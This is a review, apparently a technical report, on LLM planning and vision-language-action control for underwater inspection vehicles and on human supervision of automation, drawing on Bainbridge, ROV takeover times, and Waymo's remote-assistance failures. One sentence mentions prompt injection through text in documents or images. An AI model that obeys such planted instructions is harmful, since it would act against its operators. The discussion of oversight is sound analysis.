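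The team tested the language interface only in simulation. To test the follower, it put one real vehicle in a lake and simulated the other vehicle and the hull. The behaviour tree was unfinished, so the researchers set the mission's phases by hand. They do not report how many trials they ran and did not measure the operator's workload, so their conclusion that the interface reduces workload is premature.

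### Testing the plan before the vehicle moves

A plan can contain sensible actions in a sensible order and still fail because one of them lasts too long. Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026), in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, therefore ask the LLM only for the order of moves, such as forward, left and down. A model of the vehicle's physics then simulates the list with different durations. The program keeps the durations with the lowest cost:

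J = distance left to the goal + 0.1 × path length + 100 × collision penalty

The large factor makes nearly any detour score better than a collision. After each move, the program measures the vehicle's position and recalculates the remaining durations without calling the LLM again.

All the tests took place in simulation. In the simpler simulator, with three runs of each of five missions, an underwater vehicle and a small crewless boat reached every goal without a collision. LLM plans that skipped the check reached none of the goals. In a more realistic simulator, with ten runs per mission, the underwater vehicle again reached every goal. The boat had no collisions, but it came within the required metre of its goal in only 20% of runs.

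The comparison may overstate how much the check improved the LLM's plans. The program also generates plans by simple geometry and picks the best-scoring plan from both sources, and the paper does not report how often that plan came from the LLM. The paper is also unclear about how the durations of the unchecked plans were determined.

The best field evidence for checked planning comes from Mars. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives using waypoints that Anthropic's AI model Claude had chosen from orbital images and slope data. Before the drives, engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the drives covered 210 and 246 metres and that the engineers estimate the method halves planning time. According to *NASA uses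 Anthropic’s Claude AI to navigate Perseverance rover on Mars* (ARY News, 2026), the engineers made minor changes where Claude's data was lacking and they had ground-level images.

Two drives are a small sample, and Mars suits this method unusually well because rocks stay where they were in the orbital images and a rover that stops does not drift as an ROV would. Near a monopile, by contrast, a new obstacle such as a fishing net may have appeared since the last survey.

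### From a camera image to a movement

Vision-language-action models choose movements during the dive, so no one can review the whole route beforehand. In the simulated benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a model receives the forward camera image, six readings of rotation and acceleration, and in most cases a written instruction such as "Follow the pipeline". It returns four numbers between −1 and 1, which represent joystick positions for forward, sideways, vertical and turning movement. The firmware used on the real ROV converts these into thrust. The model issues ten sets of commands a second, but the ROV carries out five sets before the model uses a new image. At half a metre per second, the ROV travels 25 cm in that half second.

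Most of the scans require the ROV to circle at least 270 degrees around the target in the right direction and see at least 75% of each side. The seven policies differ in how they receive the instruction.

| Policy | Form of the instruction | Episodes completed, of 50 | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Code | 0 | 0 |
| U0 | Sentence | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | Sentence | 2 | 0 |
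| MemoryVLA | Sentence | 2 | 2 |
| ACT | Code | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Policy | Code | 9 | 6 |
| π0.5 | Sentence | 10 | 2 |

ACT and Diffusion Policy have no language input, yet they did about as well as π0.5. The simulated data use only 13 instructions, so a code identifies the task as well as a sentence does. The benchmark therefore does not test whether language models can follow new instructions, and the main attraction of these models is that they might. No policy followed the pipeline to the end of the task in 70 attempts. Wu and colleagues trained each model once with its standard settings, so careful tuning might raise the scores.

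*NereidVLA* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a model that outputs a short path instead of joystick positions. The model takes the instruction and four images from the last 1.5 seconds, then picks ten small displacements from a list of 1,024 that add up to a path for the next five seconds. A conventional controller follows the first part of the path before the model plans again from new images.

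Choosing from a fixed list causes rounding errors. If the ROV should advance 28 cm at each step but the list contains only 25 and 35 cm, a model that always picked 25 would leave the path 30 cm short after ten steps. The training examples instead use whichever step brings the running total closest to its target, which keeps the error within 5 cm.

In a laboratory pool, the model steered a real ROV through 80 trials, 20 for each of four tasks, and succeeded in 63. It reached a target in 18 trials, avoided obstacles in 19, reached a target behind obstacles in 14 and got through a narrow passage in 12. With so few trials, the true success rate for the passage could be between 36% and 81%. In simulation, the model succeeded in 84.4% of 500 runs, though these were 100 different set-ups, each repeated in five water and lighting conditions.

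The two teams set different tasks, so these results do not show that the model is four times as good as π0.5. Getting within 1.5 metres of a target takes much less time than circling a wreck, and the chance of a serious error grows with the length of the task. If a policy has a 98% chance of getting through any ten seconds without a serious error, and the errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of lasting two and a half minutes but only a 30% chance of lasting ten minutes.

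Large models are also slow. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs on a separate computer with a powerful graphics card, so the ROV depended on a connection to it. If the model took one second to respond while the ROV moved at 0.5 metres per second, the path would start half a metre behind the vehicle. The team corrected for this using the vehicle's estimated position when the camera took the picture. The correction depends on a good position estimate and cannot account for a diver who has swum into view since then. The pool trials included this delay, but the simulator's clock did not count computing time.

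How long a model acts between checks also matters. *AquaWAM* (2026) notes that four of the six vision-language-action models in its comparison commit to 1.6 seconds of motion before checking the result. A current of 0.2 metres per second can carry an ROV 32 cm in that time.

### What grounding and plan checks miss

*Grounding* means giving the model facts about the actual vehicle and site. Ellis and colleagues do this with an ontology, which removed GPT-OSS's error about the missing arm. The ontology also supplies each action's preconditions, but a plan can still violate them, as three of GPT-OSS's five anode plans did.

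A separate *plan validator* can enforce these conditions. It starts with a list of true statements, such as "the arm is folded", and updates the list after each planned action. If the plan reaches "press the probe against the anode" while the arm is still folded, the validator rejects the plan. The validator needs only ordinary code, and it gives the same answer every time it checks the same plan.

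Such a validator checks that a plan can run, but not that it does what the operator wanted. In the anode request, "which can then be tested" was meant to make testing part of the mission. GPT-OSS sometimes took it to mean that the vehicle should only find the anodes, so that someone could test them later. A plan based on this reading would satisfy every precondition, but the vehicle would come back without the measurements. Qwen2.5, the weaker planner, identified the mission types correctly every time, while GPT-OSS did so 87% of the time. Rewording the request would probably have helped, but operators cannot know in advance which phrases a model will misread.

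Grounding also fails when the facts are out of date. If the arm seized up yesterday and no one updated the ontology, both the LLM and the validator will treat the arm as working.

Checks based on physics also have limits. In the work of Buchholz and colleagues, the underwater vehicle's model was off by 0.42 metres after 60 seconds in the more realistic simulator, even after extra training on data from that simulator. A plan forecast to pass 0.3 metres from the steel could therefore end in a collision. In four of 200 planning trials, the LLM sent the vehicle straight towards an obstacle that called for a detour. The program avoided a collision each time by changing how long the moves lasted, but it cannot change their order, so it could not have rescued a plan with the wrong sequence of moves.

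Models that output movements leave less to validate, and they can choose badly even when they understand the picture well. On the multiple-choice test by Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of the questions about locating a target but only 33% of those about which movements to make. Some questions had several right answers, and the model had to select all of them and no others to be marked correct.

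An attacker can also manipulate an LLM through its inputs, for example with text in a document or image that the model treats as an instruction.

### Separate layers or a single model

Researchers disagree about whether to layer a language model on top of conventional control software or train one model to do the whole task, from sensors to action. Supporters of the layered design argue that people can inspect what passes between the layers. An engineer can read a list of waypoints, reject one and find out which program produced it. The team can also replace the LLM without retesting the depth controller. Celi and colleagues add that current LLMs are not predictable enough for direct control, though they do not rule it out for the future.

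Supporters of a single model can argue that dividing control into layers loses information. A planner limited to nine moves cannot express "edge around the weed while keeping the weld in view", which a human pilot does without thinking. Wu and colleagues point out that conventional systems also need new modules and tuning for each task or site. A learned model needs new examples instead. *USIM and U0* (2025) cites land robots whose models handled tasks they had not been trained on.

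The pool trials of Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest underwater evidence for learning. They trained one copy of a model on about two million examples of underwater scenes and then on navigation, and another copy on navigation alone. The first copy succeeded in 63 of 80 trials and the second in 28. By contrast, the underwater planners of Ellis and Buchholz have never controlled a real vehicle.

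Zhao and colleagues still use a conventional controller to follow the path their model produces, so the model does not cover every step from sensors to thrusters. The policies of Wu and colleagues likewise leave depth and balance to the flight controller. U0 was designed to command each thruster directly. Without extra training, it succeeded in 12.2% of 500 runs in the simulator of Zhao and colleagues. Wu and colleagues retrained it to use the joystick, and it completed no episodes. These results are weak evidence against direct thruster control, because both teams tested U0 outside the conditions it was built for.

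*UnderwaterVLA* (2025) takes a middle position, using a language model to plan the mission and model predictive control to move the vehicle. Its developers report that the system has navigated in the real world, but they have not yet tested it in the open ocean. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about what should choose the vehicle's path over the next few seconds.

The case for the layered approach is currently stronger for work close to a foundation. The best learned model failed in 17 of 80 pool trials, and an operator could not accept roughly one failure in five beside a monopile unless independent software could stop the vehicle in time. That software could compare a five-second path directly with a map, but it would first have to predict the effect of a joystick command. In open water, where a failed approach may only waste time, the flexibility of a learned model could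 matter more. None of these papers compares a conventional inspection system with a learned model on the same task.

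## What supervision demands of the operator

A learned model that fails in about one pool trial out of five can work beside a foundation only if a person or another device catches its errors. Designers often give this task to the operator, so a pilot who used to correct the vehicle's course every second now spends hours watching software do it. The pilot rarely has to intervene, but the vehicle tends to be in trouble already when they do.

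A pilot who stops steering and starts supervising also loses information. Someone who is steering knows where the vehicle is, how hard the current is pushing and where the tether runs, because every correction depends on knowing these things. Researchers call this *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is around the vehicle, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A supervisor has to rebuild that awareness from a narrow camera view, a sonar image and a few numbers.

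### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem that automation creates for operators in process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automation works and take over when it fails.

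Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. The ability to judge when and how hard to correct is especially easy to lose, and an ROV pilot on a delayed link depends on it. A pilot who is out of practice may also be unable to tell whether a fault or a clumsy correction is making the vehicle behave oddly. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the pilot then needs more skill than usual.

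Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a system behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. ROV companies could face the same problem if they recruit supervisors with little experience of piloting the vehicles manually.

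Even a skilled operator needs to know what the system is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

Automation can also hide a developing problem. Suppose an ROV is holding its position automatically in a slowly rising current, and its thrusters can resist a current of up to 0.5 metres per second. The force needed grows with the square of the current's speed, so at 0.4 metres per second the thrusters are already using 64% of their maximum thrust. The picture on the screen stays still, so the pilot sees nothing unusual until the current passes the limit and the vehicle starts to drift. A pilot holding position by hand would have noticed the joystick moving further and further from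 its centre.

Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and reports no experiment of her own. Her reasoning also applies more to some failures than to others. An operator who can safely leave the process alone for several minutes has time to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she concludes that the response has to be automatic, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

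### Watching for rare events

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep paying attention when little happens. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 research, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. She adds that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

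The inspectors at Hollandse Kust Zuid found something about once every ten and a half hours. If findings came at random at that rate, someone watching eight hours of video would have a 47% chance of seeing none. The half-hour limit is approximate and varies by task, and an inspector who is choosing camera angles has more to do than someone watching a dial. But when findings are this rare, an inspector could often lose concentration without missing one, which makes the lapse hard for anyone to notice.

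A crack detector could help with this, but it introduces *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on the software's output instead of checking other evidence. The operator may miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow advice that the picture contradicts.

Suppose a foundation has 20 cracks. An inspector working alone would find 16, and a detector would find 18. If their errors were independent and the inspector examined every picture, together they would miss 0.4 cracks on average (20 × 0.2 × 0.1). If the detector seemed so reliable that the inspector looked only at the pictures it flagged, they would miss at least 2, five times as many, even though the software was equally good.

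An alarm for every possible fault is only a partial solution. Someone still has to notice when an alarm fails, and Bainbridge warns that too many flashing lights confuse operators. She also thinks it would be a mistake to artificially increase the number of software failures to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the software.

### Normal work against recovery from failure

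Experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, then checked whether performance rose or fell as automation increased.

Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to +1. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If performance is better in the more automated condition in all three pairs, tau is +1. If it is better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

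| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |

The first result is the best supported. The fall in situation awareness only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in workload narrowly missed it. Tau also measures only how consistent the direction of an effect is, so it does not show whether an operator takes one second or one minute longer to recover.

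The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared software that only analyses information with software that also selects an action. Tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second figure suggests that operators should keep making some decisions themselves, but it probably comes from only two of the experiments, because the others do not appear to have measured manual recovery.

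In a study closer to ROV work, Li, Wickens and colleagues asked people to control a simulated robotic arm both in routine conditions and when something went wrong. The strongest pattern in the meta-analysis came from a then-unpublished study by the same researchers, probably this one. In that study, every increase in automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness.

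In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that no one can deduce from laboratory data. Most participants were students, which adds to the doubt, though the three experiments with experts showed no clear difference. An ROV company therefore cannot use these numbers to calculate how its own pilots will perform. It can still learn from them that a trial in which the software never fails will show the benefits of automation but miss the drawbacks.

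### How long a takeover takes

The delay experiments described earlier tested people who were already steering, but a supervisor has more to do before first moving the joystick. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, model a person and a machine as two loops that each observe, orient, decide and act, possibly at very different speeds. They then look for possible failures wherever information passes between the loops.

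Larwood and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The recommendation might change too often to follow or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, the controller might ignore the software or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues did not measure any times, but their method is useful for finding where a takeover could lose seconds.

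When something goes wrong with an ROV, the pilot has to notice it, look at the right display, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act. Suppose an ROV is holding position 2 metres from a monopile when station-keeping fails and a current starts to carry it towards the steel. The times below are assumed for illustration.

| Step | Pilot already steering | Supervisor, alarm sounds | Supervisor, no alarm |
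|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or alarm reaches shore | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Notice | 0.5 s | 1 s | 10 s |
| Look | 0 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Understand | 0.7 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Act, including the command's journey | 0.4 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Vehicle stops drifting | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **3.4 s** | **11.5 s** | **20.5 s** |

A current of 0.2 metres per second would carry the ROV into the steel in 10 seconds, and a current of 0.5 metres per second would do so in 4 seconds. On these assumptions, a pilot who was already steering could stop the vehicle in either current, but the supervisor would be too late in both, even with an alarm. A faster link would hardly change this, because the supervisor spends most of the response time looking and understanding what is happening.

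One possible remedy is to keep the ROV further from the steel. The necessary distance is roughly the speed of the current multiplied by the takeover time. For the supervisor with an alarm, that is 2.3 metres in the slower current and 5.75 metres in the faster one. But in the murky water of the earlier example, a faint crack was already invisible to the camera at 2.5 metres. To inspect the steel, the ROV has to work too close to it for a supervisor to take over in time, so software has to make the first response.

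Research on cars gives a rough check on these assumptions. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took control in a little under three seconds on average. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This average is much shorter than the supervisor's 11.5 seconds, but it covers only the time until the driver takes control, not until the car is safe. The drivers also sat in the vehicle with the road in front of them. A safety limit set near the average would leave many drivers too little time.

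Some faults are less urgent. If the tether snags while the ROV is holding steady, the pilot may have many minutes to inspect the snag from several angles and ask a colleague. Bainbridge describes people as impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote operator can also make a serious mistake when the vehicle is standing still. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, is examining such a case and describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report it may still revise.

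At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus was heading west in the right lane, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals.

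An empty, driverless Waymo car, a Jaguar I-Pace, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, going east, before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

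The agent did not steer the car, as is usual in remote assistance, but the agent's answer still led the car to leave a safe position. Without a reply, the car might have blocked a lane for longer than necessary. Because the car was stationary, the agent had more time to respond than a driver about to hit something.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view, overlooked the signals, misunderstood the question or inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. A better camera view, for example, would not help an agent who had misread the question. The agent also had to judge a street scene without having watched the drive that led up to it, an extreme form of the problem Bainbridge described.

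The two possible wrong answers also have very different consequences. A false "yes" makes the car wait, while a false "no" sends it past children. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a single answer may be too weak to justify moving. Suppose the car's own sensors indicate a 90% chance that the bus has active signals, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

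(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

or about one in twelve. If the car asked a second agent and also received a "No", the chance would fall to about one in 1,100, provided the two agents' errors were independent. They would not be independent if both agents were looking at the same blurred picture. Another option is for the car to stay put whenever its own cameras still detect a stop arm. Waymo's software may already weigh answers in some such way, but in this case the answer was enough to set the car moving.

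Waymo disputes that its cars are dangerous around school buses. In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, CBS News quotes the company's chief safety officer, who said that none of the events under investigation involved a collision and that he was confident the cars did better than human drivers. He also referred to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the school district, compared with at least two dozen by Waymo cars at the time. These totals do not show which drive more safely around buses, because human drivers also encounter far more of them. But on East Oltorf Street, four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting.

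Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin school bus on 25 March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that regulators have also opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's earlier software recall worked. A remote agent may have had no part in many of these events, so they are not all evidence about supervision.

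In September 2026, the NTSB still described its findings on the January case as preliminary. CBS News reported at the start of the inquiry that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it could take up to 24 months.

In another Waymo incident that the NTSB is investigating, software handled the moments when only braking could help, and a remote agent assisted afterwards. This division of work suits urgent events better. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says a remote agent contacted the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

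### Moving ROV pilots ashore

*Study of the Advantages and Disadvantages of Shore-Based ROV Inspections and Operations* (Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues, 2025) examines what changes when companies move ROV pilots from ships to control rooms on land. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, did the study for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. They reviewed earlier research and held nine interviews with 24 people from five oil and gas companies and four suppliers. They estimate that conventional operations from a crewed ship still make up 90 to 99% of ROV inspection and repair work on the Norwegian shelf, though companies now relatively often steer a ship's ROV from land.

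The study finds that working from shore benefits the people involved. Pilots on ships usually work 12-hour shifts for two weeks, while those ashore can work eight hours and go home. Their control room does not move with the waves, and an employer can easily replace someone who falls ill. One interviewee said that people offshore often delay reporting an illness because of the trouble it causes. Specialists can join for the few hours the team needs them, without spending two weeks on a ship. Thieme and colleagues expect rested staff to collect better data, provided that video quality does not suffer.

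Some of the losses come from the link. Interviewees considered variation in delay a critical factor in handling the ROV precisely. When the video reaching an inspector ashore was poor, the inspector sometimes had to analyse the recording after the dive, too late to ask the pilot for a closer look. The inspection then depended on the pilot having noticed anything important while steering.

Other losses come from dividing the team. On a ship, the inspector can point at the pilot's screen to warn of an obstacle. A team spread over several places has to explain the same thing in words, and the researchers mention that a misunderstanding could lead someone to open the wrong valve. Eight-hour shifts also require three handovers a day instead of two. A pilot ashore may switch sites within a day, with little time to learn how they differ. Old installations make this worse, since their drawings may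 be inaccurate and experienced staff may know details that no document contains.

The study gives a reason to be careful about reducing the crew in the hope that AI will let one pilot do the work of two. An ROV's two pilots usually work with an inspector who concentrates on the pictures. When a pilot also acts as inspector, the tether may catch on an anode while that pilot is examining the steel. Thieme and colleagues therefore report that inspections should always have someone who only watches the screen for findings.

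Thieme and colleagues discuss what earlier researchers called the "core contradiction" of automation. The more automated an operation is, the less demanding it is for the pilot in normal conditions, and the more suddenly the demands rise when something unexpected happens. Some interviewees still favoured more automation, because people get tired after days in front of a screen and software could make inspections more consistent. Others warned that if software collects the data and people analyse it only after the dive, they may discover damage once the vehicle has left.

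The study is best read as a well-informed list of the possible risks and benefits of shore control. It cannot show whether shore control is safer, because it compares no accident rates and measures no one's performance. The companies chose who took part, few of the participants were ROV pilots, and several of the companies sell or use the systems in question. Thieme and colleagues recommend a separate study of pilots' experience and another of AI and autonomy, which their study hardly covers.

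### What keeps an operator capable

Critics of Bainbridge's view can reply that operators also make errors under manual control. A pilot who holds an ROV still by hand for six hours will make mistakes that a depth controller would not. Onnasch and colleagues found that performance usually improves with automation as long as the automation works. If failures are rare enough, this benefit may outweigh operators' worse recovery from them. That depends on how often the software fails and how much damage each failure causes, and neither can be inferred from the experiments.

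Automation's effect on workload is less clear. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Automation therefore seems to help most when the operator has too much to do, but an ROV pilot on a quiet inspection may have too little to do.

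Displays can restore some of the information that a supervisor loses. For the ROV in a rising current, a bar showing how much thrust remains would reveal the problem before the vehicle moved. An alarm that shows which function failed and brings up the right camera could shorten the time the operator needs to look and understand. If it cut that time from 7 seconds to 3 in the earlier example, the total would fall from 11.5 to 7.5 seconds, which is fast enough for the slower current but not for the faster one. Bainbridge cautions that a display designed for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones, and that operators who rely on computer-generated displays will struggle if these fail too.

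Practice is the most direct remedy for fading skill. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A pilot who works 190 eight-hour shifts a year and steers by hand for 15 minutes in each would get about 47 hours of practice. Without those sessions, the same pilot would take over only about three times a year if the software failed once every 500 hours. Simulators can add rare faults, but only those someone has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways to investigate problems.

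Staffing also matters, because an operator who supervises several vehicles has to work out the situation again each time they switch vehicles. A rule that the operator must always be ready to take over, such as the one in the 2026 ship code, does not give the operator the time or skill to do so. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice on the job. An ROV company that expects to save a pilot's wages would have to subtract the cost of that training from the savings.

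## One operator for several vehicles

Companies can spread the cost of an operator's wages and training across several vehicles by having one person supervise them all. They usually describe the arrangement as a ratio, such as one operator to ten boats. The ratio alone is a poor measure of safety, which also depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long they can wait for it and whether they are likely to need it at the same moment.

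### Neglect time and fan-out

In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without the operator's attention. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to understand its situation and set it going again. The number of vehicles, called the *fan-out*, is

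fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an ROV can follow a cable alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. During those 9 minutes the operator has time to help three other ROVs, for a total of four. This works perfectly only if the vehicles need help in strict rotation. The operator then works without a break, spending minutes 0 to 3 on the first ROV, 3 to 6 on the second, and so on, and returning to the first at minute 12, just as it needs help again.

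The estimate changes with the conditions. If silt cuts the neglect time to 3 minutes, the fan-out falls to two, but all four ROVs are already in the water. The formula also covers only vehicles that can signal when they need help, and an ROV whose software overlooks a crack sends no request. To catch such errors, the operator has to check each vehicle regularly, which adds to the interaction time and lowers the fan-out.

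### Requests that arrive at random

In practice, several vehicles may need the operator at once. Engineers have long studied the same problem in factories, where one repairer looks after several machines that break down at random. The four ROVs can be modelled in the same way by assuming that the time each spends alone and the time it spends with the operator vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 9 and 3 minutes. Short times are then common and very long ones occasional.

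Let r be the interaction time divided by the neglect time, here 1/3. The probability that no vehicle needs help is

P₀ = 1 / (1 + 4r + 12r² + 24r³ + 24r⁴) = 1/4.85 = 0.206

The five terms in the bracket stand for zero to four vehicles needing help. The operator is therefore busy for the remaining 79% of the time and completes 0.794/3 = 0.265 interactions a minute, so each of the four vehicles has one every 15.1 minutes. The vehicle spends 9 of those minutes working alone and 3 with the operator, so it waits an average of 3.1 minutes.

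| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait per request | Vehicles working alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 min | 0.75 |
| 2 | 47% | 0.8 min | 1.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.8 min | 1.96 |
| 4 | 79% | 3.1 min | 2.38 |
| 5 | 89% | 4.9 min | 2.67 |
| 6 | 95% | 7.0 min | 2.84 |

With four vehicles, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, but requests still wait because idle time can't be saved for busy periods. A fifth vehicle adds less than a third of a vehicle's worth of unaided work and makes the other four wait longer. Some requests also wait much longer than the average. With four vehicles, about one in 13 waits more than ten minutes.

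An ROV hovering in open water can usually wait 3.1 minutes for an operator without danger, because station-keeping holds it in place, though the dive takes longer than planned. The exception is an emergency, such as a failure of station-keeping, when a current of 0.2 metres per second would carry the ROV 37 metres in that time. Delay is a bigger problem for a driverless car that needs help with the road ahead, because it often has nowhere to wait except its lane. If ten vehicles a minute use that lane, 31 will arrive behind the car before an operator answers.

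Two arrangements with the same ratio can have very different waits. If vehicles run alone for 30 seconds and need help for 10, the fan-out is still four, but the average wait is about 10 seconds. Sharing operators also shortens waits, because a request can go to whoever is free. Forty vehicles served by a pool of ten operators would wait 0.9 minutes on average instead of 3.1. But an operator from a pool hasn't followed the vehicle and may need longer to understand the situation. For one operator with four vehicles, an extra minute per interaction raises the average wait from 3.1 to 5.2 minutes.

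### When many vehicles need help at once

The queue calculation assumes that vehicles request help independently. But four ROVs at the same wind farm are in the same current. If it becomes too strong for their software, all four may request help at once, and if each request takes 3 minutes to handle, the last ROV will wait 9 minutes. Requests that share a cause are *correlated*. A storm, a failed satellite or a faulty software update could also cause correlated requests.

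A pool of operators copes well when vehicles happen to need help at the same time, but not when a single cause makes many of them need it at once. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, according to Waymo (2026). The company doesn't publish how often the cars need help, but if each car sent a request every 30 minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, the fleet would send 100 requests a minute. That would keep 50 agents busy on average, and only about one request in 200 would have to wait.

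Suppose that 1,000 of the cars send a request at the same moment. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, but the other 2,000 cars are still sending 67 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 73 a minute and takes 14 minutes to clear. It takes longer if the cars that get an answer meet the same problem at the next junction. Clearing the backlog within one minute would take more than 500 agents, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, so extra staff alone are an expensive way to handle correlated requests.

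### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but sometimes asks an agent for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, the agents fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its service was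 young, and says it had worked in smaller outages, but this time more cars were using it at once.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Other accounts give this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but "stoppages" is more plausible, since one car could stop several times and 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. These stoppages amount to roughly one for every four or five of the 7,000 dark signals crossed, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same events.

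Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. An agent has no reason to do this if the system treats each request as a separate case.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the mayor contacted Waymo's executives himself and got through almost immediately.

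Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The disruption lasted into the next day. A company spokesman told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The fire department's deputy chief said remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them.

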